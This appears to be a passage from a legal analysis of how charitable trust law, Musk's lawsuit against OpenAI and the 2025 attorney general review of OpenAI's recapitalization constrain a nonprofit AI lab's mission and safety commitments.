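Neither the American nor the European test measures how safe a dataset or model is. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries in the LAION-5B dataset that it suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. A month later, the Hamburg court held that creating the original dataset was noncommercial scientific research. The court did not need to consider the abuse images, because the exception depends on who controlled an organisation and why it copied the works.

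The directive requires research organisations to store their copies with "an appropriate level of security", but this protects the owners of the copied works and would not stop an organisation from releasing a dangerous model. In fair use cases, judges can consider whether copying benefits the public, but a developer that has bought a licence for every work does not need the defence, however careless it is about safety.

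The tests may favor a lab that publishes openly, even when caution would be safer. LAION's free publication was the main evidence that its purpose was noncommercial. A nonprofit lab that kept a dangerous model secret would lack that evidence, though it would not be giving any company preferential access. If it instead gave the model to a few companies for safety testing before release, a court might have to decide whether that was preferential access, and whether any of those companies had a decisive influence on the lab.

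## Charitable trusts: when mission statements and donations bind a lab

Charity law can make a lab keep its mission, whereas tax and copyright law can only take away its tax exemption or its defence to a lawsuit. A court that finds a breach of charitable trust can order directors to use the charity's assets for the promised purpose, remove the directors, or make other people return what they took. It is hard to prove that a promise binds the lab, because much of what AI labs publish about their missions has no legal force of its own.

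### The purpose clause and the restricted gift

The purpose clause in a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation limits what the nonprofit may do with everything it owns. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), the California Supreme Court held that a corporation organised solely for charity holds all its assets in charitable trust for the purposes it has declared. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court treated a founder's gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift, subject to the limits in the certificate and bylaws. OpenAI (2025) cited both cases when it asked a court to reject Elon Musk's lawsuit without a trial, arguing that every gift to a charity carries these limits and that Musk's gifts were no different.

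A charity's purpose clause ties it to that purpose, not to good works in general. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Los Angeles nonprofit leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. A California appeals court held that the nonprofit could not give up running a hospital, however worthy the clinics were. A judge following that case might not have accepted the December 2024 plan for OpenAI's nonprofit to give up control of AI development and fund health care and education instead.

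A donor can also create a trust by restricting a gift. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. UCLA took the money but did not appoint anyone who qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

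Such a restriction can be much more precise than a purpose clause, but it covers only the donor's own money, so a donor who gives a lab $5 million for safety research has no say over the billions the lab raises elsewhere.

### What a court looks for

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed three requirements for a charitable trust in her 15 January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The person creating the trust (the settlor) must show an intention to create one, the trust must cover identifiable property, and its purpose must be charitable.

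Intention is usually the hardest element of a trust to prove. The settlor must mean to impose a duty, and words such as "I hope" or "I would like" normally leave the decision to the recipient. The property can be money, shares or patents. OpenAI argued that Musk's time, advice, reputation and contacts could not count, because a person's labour is not property that someone else can hold in trust.

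The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, accepts charitable trusts with purposes as broad as promoting research or relieving poverty. But a gift to a charity creates a trust, as the Restatement defines the term, only if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes.

Suppose two donors each give a nonprofit AI lab $10 million. One writes that she is thrilled to support the lab's mission. The other signs a letter with the lab that limits the money to testing models for dangerous behaviour and requires anything unspent after five years to go to a university. If the lab spends all $20 million on chips to train a new model, the second donor has a strong claim, but the first probably has none, since training models is part of the mission.

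### OpenAI's mission texts

OpenAI has described its mission in its certificate of incorporation, its public Charter and its annual tax returns. These descriptions differ in wording and legal force.

| Text | What it commits OpenAI to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, December 2015 | Funding AI research, development and distribution that will benefit the public; seeking to open-source technology "when applicable" | Binds the directors; attorneys general can enforce it |
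| Amended certificate, April 2020 | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity; seeking to distribute the technology for the public benefit "when applicable" | The same, in place of the 2015 wording |
| Charter, April 2018 | Broadly shared benefits, long-term safety, and help for a rival project that is close to AGI | Board policy; evidence of how the board understood the purpose |
| Tax returns, 2016 to 2024 | Changing summaries of the mission | Sworn descriptions; evidence, but not a source of duties |

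The 2020 amendment dropped the promise to seek to open-source technology, a year after OpenAI had created the capped-profit company. The promise was never strict, since its qualifier "when applicable" left a lot to the directors' judgment. Michael Dorff, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a nonprofit may change its purpose only when the original one is defunct (Meyer, 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). OpenAI could answer that the new clause states the same aim in different words. Even if the change was valid, there is a good argument that money OpenAI received before April 2020 is still subject to the 2015 wording.

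In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and cared about safety if that project came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

A court would have great difficulty enforcing the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. Nobody in particular has a right to that help, and OpenAI's board decides whether a rival qualifies. The Charter also commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI. OpenAI's lawyers quoted that commitment in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general but did not mention the promise to stop. The mission-first terms in early investors' contracts would have helped OpenAI if it had stopped competing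 and an investor had sued, but they gave the public no right to make it stop.

The tax returns have had the most attention because OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission. Its return for 2024, released in November 2025, gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", whereas the previous two returns had promised AI that "safely benefits humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, thought it showed that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. He also thought it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor OpenAI Group's mentioned it, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

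OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return matters less than it seems to. The word appeared there only for 2022 and 2023, although every earlier return had mentioned "safe" AI technology. The new wording had been in the certificate since 2020, so the change made the return match the legal document. OpenAI also says elsewhere that it will pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI, and it accepted specific safety conditions in the restructuring agreements.

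In the same return, OpenAI also stopped calling its work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a description it had used in every return from 2016 to 2023. It had already dropped a sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities from its 2018 return. In a dispute over whether OpenAI has kept to its purpose, an attorney general could use the old returns as OpenAI's own account of what that purpose meant.

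### Musk's gifts and the promises around them

Musk's lawsuit was mainly about the other source of obligation, a donor's restricted gift. He gave about $38 million, according to the undisputed facts in the January 2026 ruling, which was more than a quarter of the $133.2 million in contributions that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer put the figure at about $45 million. The $38 million included $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between 2016 and 2020, and Musk gave most of the rest in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017.

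Nobody drew up a contract or a gift agreement. The nearest thing to a restricted gift was four Tesla cars, which went to the four employees Musk had named.

Musk's best evidence of what he intended when he began to give is the founders' emails from 2015, which describe a technology that "would be owned by the foundation and used for the good of the world". But the emails describe a shared plan, and a donor can agree with a charity's plan without making his gift conditional on it.

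More evidence comes from late 2017, when the founders had decided that donations would not cover the cost of AGI and were arguing over a for-profit company. On 20 September, Musk wrote that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. The next day, Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, a director who also worked for Musk.

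Brockman's private notes from that November suggest he did not fully mean it. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

These notes are stronger evidence of dishonesty than of a trust. A donor cannot attach conditions to money he has already given, and by September 2017 Musk had stopped his quarterly payments. From then on he paid only the rent, including just under $10 million after he left the board in February 2018. Even if the 2017 emails created a trust, it might have covered only about a quarter of his gifts.

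OpenAI also had evidence that Musk's objection was to losing control. During the same discussions, he had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". His suggestion of folding OpenAI into his own car company makes it hard to argue that he insisted on an independent nonprofit, though the ruling notes that he kept calling OpenAI a philanthropic endeavour.

### The rulings before trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing. On 5 August 2024, he filed a new lawsuit in federal court that eventually included 26 claims. In December, he asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit business while the case continued.

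On 4 March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. An applicant for an injunction ordinarily has to show that he is likely to win, and she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The emails supported Musk, but he had also considered making OpenAI for-profit. When she asked at an earlier hearing why he gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, his lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust".

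The refusal still worried OpenAI's supporters. The judge said that if a trust existed, the balance of fairness would favour Musk, and she offered him an early trial because of the public interest. Dorff told a journalist that OpenAI's directors could be personally liable if they completed a conversion that a court later found illegal. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical, and told Meyer that without a binding contract, a donor has no more control over a charity's later choices than a parent has over a grown child's career.

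In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if the evidence could not support it. It made two main arguments against the trust, besides objecting to donors suing at all.

The first concerned the route the money took. Musk gave through YC.org, a charity connected to the startup investor Y Combinator, and through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when the money goes in, gives up ownership, and can only recommend where the charity should send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore donated to these intermediaries and not to OpenAI. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor could not sue his own fund for charging excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because Musk was complaining about what the final recipient did with the money,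 and the intermediaries had sent it where he advised. She added that OpenAI's rule would leave a large share of charitable gifts without protection.

OpenAI also argued that the gifts had no specific purpose. The restrictions Musk claimed were the same commitments OpenAI had made to the public, and its tax returns and audited accounts, which Musk had access to and did not object to, reported no restricted donations. Musk answered that he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge held that a donor's condition can match the charity's existing mission, just as a gift to a research hospital can be for medical research.

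One weakness of that comparison is that a gift for research excludes part of what a research hospital does, such as treating patients, while Musk's claimed terms described the whole organisation. If those terms are enough to create a trust, almost any founding donor who admired a charity's structure could claim one. OpenAI's position also has a drawback, since a donor who supports exactly what a charity promises would have less power to enforce the promise than a donor who asks for something extra.

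The judge found only that the evidence conflicted on whether Musk had attached the two terms, and that the claim should go to trial. She also left Microsoft in the case, over a claim that it had helped OpenAI breach its duties. She cited a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

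### The trial and the verdict

Opening statements began in Oakland on 28 April 2026, and the trial lasted three weeks. Musk testified for three days and told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Witnesses also testified about Altman's dismissal in 2023 and the board's supervision of him.

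OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Altman testified that Musk had sought more and more control, and that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had spent Musk's $38 million "exactly as intended". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said in her closing argument that Musk had donated the money without conditions and therefore had no charitable trust to enforce.

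Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit business dismantled. He also wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

On 18 May, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims against OpenAI and Microsoft too late, after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict. The remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit from Musk. The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

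Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as her own decision, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims. The verdict implies that Musk knew or should have known about the events he complained of by a certain date. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether those events breached a trust, and no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created one. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the decision was substantive, not technical, and that the facts showed OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit, but the verdict does not go that far.

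### The three-year limit and the appeal

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed on 5 August 2024, so his claim was too late if the period began before 5 August 2021. Under the discovery rule, the period begins when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or has enough information that a reasonable person would investigate. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023.

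The evidence against him had built up over several years:

- In 2017, by his own testimony, he began to suspect that Altman and Brockman were tricking him.
- In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company, and he did not reply.
- In March 2019, Altman sent him the draft announcement. Musk asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit company.
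- In September 2020, he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

The last of these is the most damaging, since it is close to the accusation Musk made in court four years later. His best answer was that OpenAI had told him only part of the story. In 2019, Altman wrote that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit", but there is no evidence that he gave Musk the details of the profit cap. He also did not tell Musk that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Before trial, the judge thought this answer good enough to put to a jury. The jury rejected it in less than two hours.

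A time limit on lawsuits is especially hard on donors when a charity changes gradually. At the first sign of commercial activity, a donor may have too little evidence of a breach to sue, but a donor who waits for more evidence may find that the time limit started at that first sign. The limit also protects charities, which could not plan if donors could challenge decisions decades later, after staff and investors had relied on them.

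Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No ruling on the appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Musk would have a better chance with a legal argument, such as that the 2023 investment was a separate breach with its own three-year period. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial rather than a ruling that a trust existed.

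Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, much longer than a donor has. If OpenAI breached its trust when it moved its staff and technology into the capped-profit company in March 2019, a donor who knew about it had until March 2022 to sue, but California has until March 2029. OpenAI could still object to the delay, since it says it reported the new structure to the attorney general's office in 2020. Delaware has no comparable fixed period. Its Court of Chancery can refuse a claim after unreasonable delay, but it is less clear that this would bar a claim by the state.

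Time is therefore a smaller obstacle for the attorneys general than their own acceptance of the 2025 recapitalization. Both accepted it on conditions and would find it awkward to attack it now. Their stronger claims would be about later conduct, such as a breach of those conditions.

### Who else may sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court let a minority of the college's trustees sue to stop the majority from switching it from osteopathy to conventional medicine. The court ruled this way partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. It wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, but it saw less risk in suits by trustees, who are few and already responsible for the charity.

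Dissenting directors are probably the best-placed private enforcers at an AI lab, since they see the board papers and can object before a transaction closes. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a nonprofit director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing the seat, but a former director cannot start one. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley therefore lost this way of challenging the new board's actions when they left OpenAI's board on Altman's return in November 2023.

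Whether donors can sue is less certain. Under the traditional rule, stated expressly in the Restatement (Second) of Trusts in 1959, a donor who keeps no right to get the property back cannot sue. The third edition, in 2012, included the settlor among those who can. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule and held that Musk could sue both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest in the trust. OpenAI pointed out that no California appeals court had clearly adopted the change, and that federal judges in Los Angeles had refused to let donors sue in 2016 and 2025. It also argued that the donor in *L.B. Research* had kept rights over the money. The judge replied that the money would have gone to another university, not back to the donor. Her ruling does not bind other courts, so the next donor to sue a lab may have to win the same argument again.

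California's Corporations Code lists who can sue over a charity's assets: the charity, its officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises. The attorney general declined to authorise Musk. OpenAI argued that the list covers only charities incorporated in California. Gonzalez Rogers thought it also applied to a Delaware charity that is based in California and does most of its work there, which would matter for any lab with the same arrangement.

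Others must show a special interest, meaning a stake in the trust that the general public does not share. Students at a small endowed school might have one, unlike most beneficiaries of an AI lab's mission. A group of former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Musk in 2025 that called nonprofit control a crucial part of OpenAI's strategy, but supporting his case did not give them a claim of their own. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk did not get an answer about the trust even though he had the money, the emails and a judge willing to let a donor sue.

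A donor who wants to bind a lab can avoid most of these problems with a written agreement that names the permitted use, requires separate accounts, gives the donor a right to regular reports, and sends the money to another charity if the lab breaks the terms. The right to redirect the money gives the donor a contractual interest, which supports a claim even in a court that follows the older rule. The reports make it more likely that the donor will discover a breach before the time to sue runs out.

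## Attorney general review when a charity restructures

An attorney general can protect a charity's assets even without a restricted gift or a donor's emails. The attorney general usually reviews a charity when it sells its main business or reorganises it for private investors. The review covers whether the charity's purpose will survive, whether the charity will get fair value for what it gives up, whether insiders will gain, and whether the board had a sound reason for the change.

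The power to act on a review's findings varies by state and type of charity. In the 1990s, New York required a charity to get a court's approval before selling substantially all its assets. California requires the attorney general's consent for the sale of a nonprofit hospital, but has no similar statute for AI labs. If OpenAI had insisted on its restructuring plans, California and Delaware would have had to sue and prove their case to stop it.

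### Hospitals that tried to change their purpose

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a California appeals court ruled that a charity could not switch from running a hospital to running clinics. The charity had leased its hospital building to a hospital company for 25 years from May 1971, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million after two years. The court ruled this way because every purpose in the charity's articles of incorporation assumed a working hospital, and because the charity had described itself as a hospital to donors and tax authorities.

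The case also involved a settlement with insiders, the Franciscan order whose sisters had worked at the hospital. A month after the lease began, the order claimed $16 million for the sisters' past services. The board settled by promising pensions to every sister over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital, at an initial cost of about $309,600 a year. The courts struck down the settlement because the hospital had already paid everything the order asked for when the sisters did the work.

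In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), New York judge Bernard Fried refused to let a teaching hospital sell its Manhattan buildings to a cancer centre and a property developer for $41 million. The hospital planned to close and run clinics in Harlem and Brooklyn instead. The attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed the sale. The hospital had to show that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote its purposes. After a 13-day hearing, Fried found that it had shown neither.

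Fried accepted that the buildings might have been fairly valued. But the directors had relied on an adviser who told them the hospital's business was worth nothing, though two other hospital groups offered money to keep the hospital open. One would have guaranteed its losses for five years and invested up to $15 million, and the other promised at least $3 million a year for ten years. The adviser gave the board incomplete accounts of both offers and stood to earn 1% of the price, about $410,000, if a deal closed. Two directors did not know that the fee depended on a deal.

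The order of events counted most against the board. It received an unexpected offer for the buildings in January 1999, decided to sell, and only then chose clinics as the new mission and hired consultants to write a plan supporting it. Fried held that a charity should change its central mission only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

OpenAI's critics could make a similar argument about its December 2024 plan, since investors had made their money conditional on a new structure. OpenAI would answer that it needed the money to pursue its existing mission, whereas the New York hospital could have continued without selling. An attorney general would need the board's records to judge between these arguments, and official minutes may not be enough. The hospital's board secretary wrote only one page of minutes for a crucial meeting. The court ordered the hospital to hand over the staff's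 notes, which ran to 26 pages and recorded objections from 20 doctors.

### Insurers that became companies

Nonprofit health insurers began converting to for-profit companies in the 1990s, and states had to decide how much of the insurers' value belonged to charity. In 1993, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it owed charity nothing more, because the parent was still a nonprofit. Consumer groups, legislators and the state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, disagreed. In 1996 Blue Cross gave up the value of the whole business, and two new foundations received about $3 billion in cash and shares.

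WellPoint later tried to buy CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., with a final offer of $1.37 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, refused CareFirst's conversion to a for-profit company on 5 March 2003, and it stayed a nonprofit. Larsen found that the price was too low and that the directors had not properly considered whether the insurer needed to convert at all. Executives had also negotiated tens of millions of dollars in bonuses and severance for themselves.

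Both decisions came from industry regulators that could refuse approval, so they are imperfect precedents for an attorney general reviewing an AI lab. The Blue Cross case is still a useful comparison because OpenAI made a similar argument. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that its plan was not a "conversion" because the nonprofit would remain in control. Blue Cross had also kept control of WellPoint, but that did not settle how much it owed. The comparison fits OpenAI's 2019 transaction better than its 2025 one, because the nonprofit moved its staff and technology into a business with private investors in 2019.

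### Delaware's standard for charity directors

Delaware law matters most for OpenAI because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which was more lenient toward directors with conflicts of interest than the New York ruling was. Fred Kirby was chairman of Alleghany and president of his family's charitable foundation, which owned 15% of the company. He and the foundation's other three directors, his siblings, all held large blocks of Alleghany stock. The tax limit on private foundations' business holdings required the foundation to sell most of its shares by 1986.

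In 1985 the foundation swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. It did not look for other buyers or hire an investment bank to judge the price. The state's attorney general argued that the directors had breached their duties. The court upheld the swap as fundamentally fair, even if the directors had a conflict of interest. The two sides had exchanged shares at market prices, after Alleghany's bankers had asked for a discount.

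The court also held that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". In its April 2025 open letter, Not For Private Gain relied on this duty to argue that the nonprofit could not give up control of OpenAI at any price. *Oberly* allows that argument because the Kirby foundation only exchanged one investment for another and could make the same grants with either, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up its main means of influencing how AGI is built. The letter compared this to a nonprofit dedicated to safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

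### The review of OpenAI

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she had three criteria:

- OpenAI's public safety mission had to come before the for-profit's financial interests.
- The nonprofit had to keep control of the for-profit.
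- The nonprofit had to be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

Jennings worked with Bonta's office and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. A state that hires its own bank avoids the problem in the New York hospital case, where the charity's adviser was paid to close a sale.

Critics of OpenAI's plan disagreed about what the states should protect. On 9 April 2025, more than 50 California foundations, unions and civic groups asked Attorney General Bonta to value OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer that amount to independent nonprofits. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the amount at up to $300 billion. That was OpenAI's entire valuation at the time, so it included shares that investors had paid for. One signatory, the California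 Wellness Foundation, was created through a similar transfer when the insurer HealthNet became a for-profit company.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, as Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta had urged. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the new plan could still leave the charity with little power, because a controlling shareholder normally elects directors but does not run the business. It asked the states to require OpenAI Group's directors to put the mission first in everything they did.

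OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition that a transaction with no change of control did not require a valuation of the charity's assets. They also argued that the health insurance cases were based on a statute that did not apply to OpenAI. This was a fair point about the statute, but the court in *Queen of Angels* relied on the general law of charitable trusts, which covers any California charity.

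In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. The newsletter Obsolete quotes their warning that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it. Charity law thus let them press OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety while they decided whether to accept the company's restructuring.

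OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day. Microsoft also had to agree. According to Fortune (2025), it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

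### What OpenAI agreed to

Delaware's conditions largely match those in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed. The table lists the main terms and some of their limits.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation and follows the principles in the OpenAI Charter | The Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation |
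| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, through its Class N stock, and can remove them | Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote |
| Safety decisions | OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | For most other decisions, they need only weigh the two |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | A board document from September 2024, which OpenAI has not published, sets out its authority |
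| Public reports | OpenAI Group reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | OpenAI largely decides what to include |
| Notice to California | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to changes in OpenAI Group's mission or the Class N rights | The attorney general can object but has no automatic veto |

The other shareholders have limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain notes that they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. The Foundation would lose some of this protection if OpenAI Group issued more shares and diluted the Foundation's stake.

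The rule on safety decisions may be harder to apply. Releasing a model despite a failed safety test is plainly a safety issue, but it is less clear whether the rule covers lobbying against an AI safety bill or cutting the budget for safety research. Not For Private Gain criticized the lack of any explicit mention of lobbying. The memorandum covers all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can bring a subject under the rule by making a decision about it.

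Another term could matter as much as the power to halt a release. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. A charity that depends on a company for information seldom has this right. It would let the Foundation get the people and computing power to run its own safety tests, but only if the Foundation asks for them.

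### How enforceable the terms are

Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the text sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI Group failed to publish an annual report, Bonta could ask a judge to order one, and would probably succeed. If the company released a model that the Safety and Security Committee had told it to hold back, a court order might come too late.

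Bonta also reserved all his other rights, so he could sue under ordinary charity law and ask a court to remove the Foundation's directors. But the attorneys general had their greatest bargaining power before the transaction closed, because undoing the recapitalization would be difficult after investors had traded billions of dollars of shares. Judge Fried described the same danger in the New York case, where the hospital had hoped to shut down before asking for approval. Refusing the sale by then would have been "a pyrrhic victory", since no order could easily have brought the hospital back.

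The memorandum's only parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, although OpenAI Group has to carry out many of the promises. If OpenAI Group broke one, the state might therefore have to sue the Foundation for failing to make OpenAI Group comply. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the Foundation's behalf.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also relied on OpenAI's own documents and representations when he agreed not to object, including its representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The state did not certify that any of this was true. His agreement was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, which protects California if OpenAI misled it. If, for example, OpenAI had withheld a valuation showing that the Foundation deserved twice as many shares, Bonta could argue that he was free to challenge the deal,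 but he would first have to find out about the valuation.

The Foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N stock, and under the memorandum the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up. The Foundation would then lose its right to approve a sale of the company or a change in the company's mission. A surrender of the stock is not named in the list of events that require 21 days' notice, though it would probably count as a change of control. The directors would also need to show that giving up control served the mission. Under *Oberly*, a court could block the surrender if it threatened the charity's purpose, but an attorney general would have to bring the case quickly.

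When the deal closed, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so those directors have divided duties. Within a year, the memorandum requires at least one more Foundation director who is not on OpenAI Group's board. It also requires yearly training on the directors' different duties, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

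A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. Obsolete doubted the independence of four of the eight directors: Sam Altman, who runs the company, and three whose other businesses buy from OpenAI or could gain from its work. If none of the four counted as independent, the board would not have an independent majority.

### Whether 26% was a fair price

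The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, then valued at about $130 billion, was much larger than the roughly $30 billion stake first reported in January 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the earlier stake was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used. The increase came partly from a larger share and partly from a rise in OpenAI's valuation, since a 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a total value of $500 billion.

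Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked the states in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject a proposed $100 billion stake for OpenAI's charity. It argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. On that view, a larger stake would not have solved the problem, because the charity had already lost control of its business.

The price depends partly on whether the nonprofit gave up any control. Investors usually pay a control premium, an extra amount for a stake that lets them run a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, thought control alone was worth 20–40% of OpenAI, according to Obsolete. At a $500 billion valuation, that is $100–200 billion, before counting the charity's share of profits. OpenAI's lawyers argued that no premium was due because control was not changing hands.

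Each side is partly right. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint directors and halt releases, so it did not sell control outright. But it gave up some of its earlier power to manage the whole business and put the mission first in every decision, and there is no public evidence that anyone valued what it lost. If full control was worth $100 billion and the nonprofit lost half of it, for example, fair compensation would have been $50 billion on top of its financial stake.

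The Foundation received more than the $97.4 billion Elon Musk offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, but this does not settle whether it received fair value. OpenAI's valuation rose after the offer. At the $340 billion valuation investors were discussing around the time of his offer, a 26% stake would have been worth about $88 billion. Musk was also bidding for control, which the nonprofit kept in part. OpenAI's lawyers called his bid a sham intended to disrupt its fundraising, and a competitor's bid is a poor measure of fair value if the bidder does not expect to pay.

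The warrant partly makes up for the lost profit caps, but outsiders cannot calculate its value because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Obsolete cites a report that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation.

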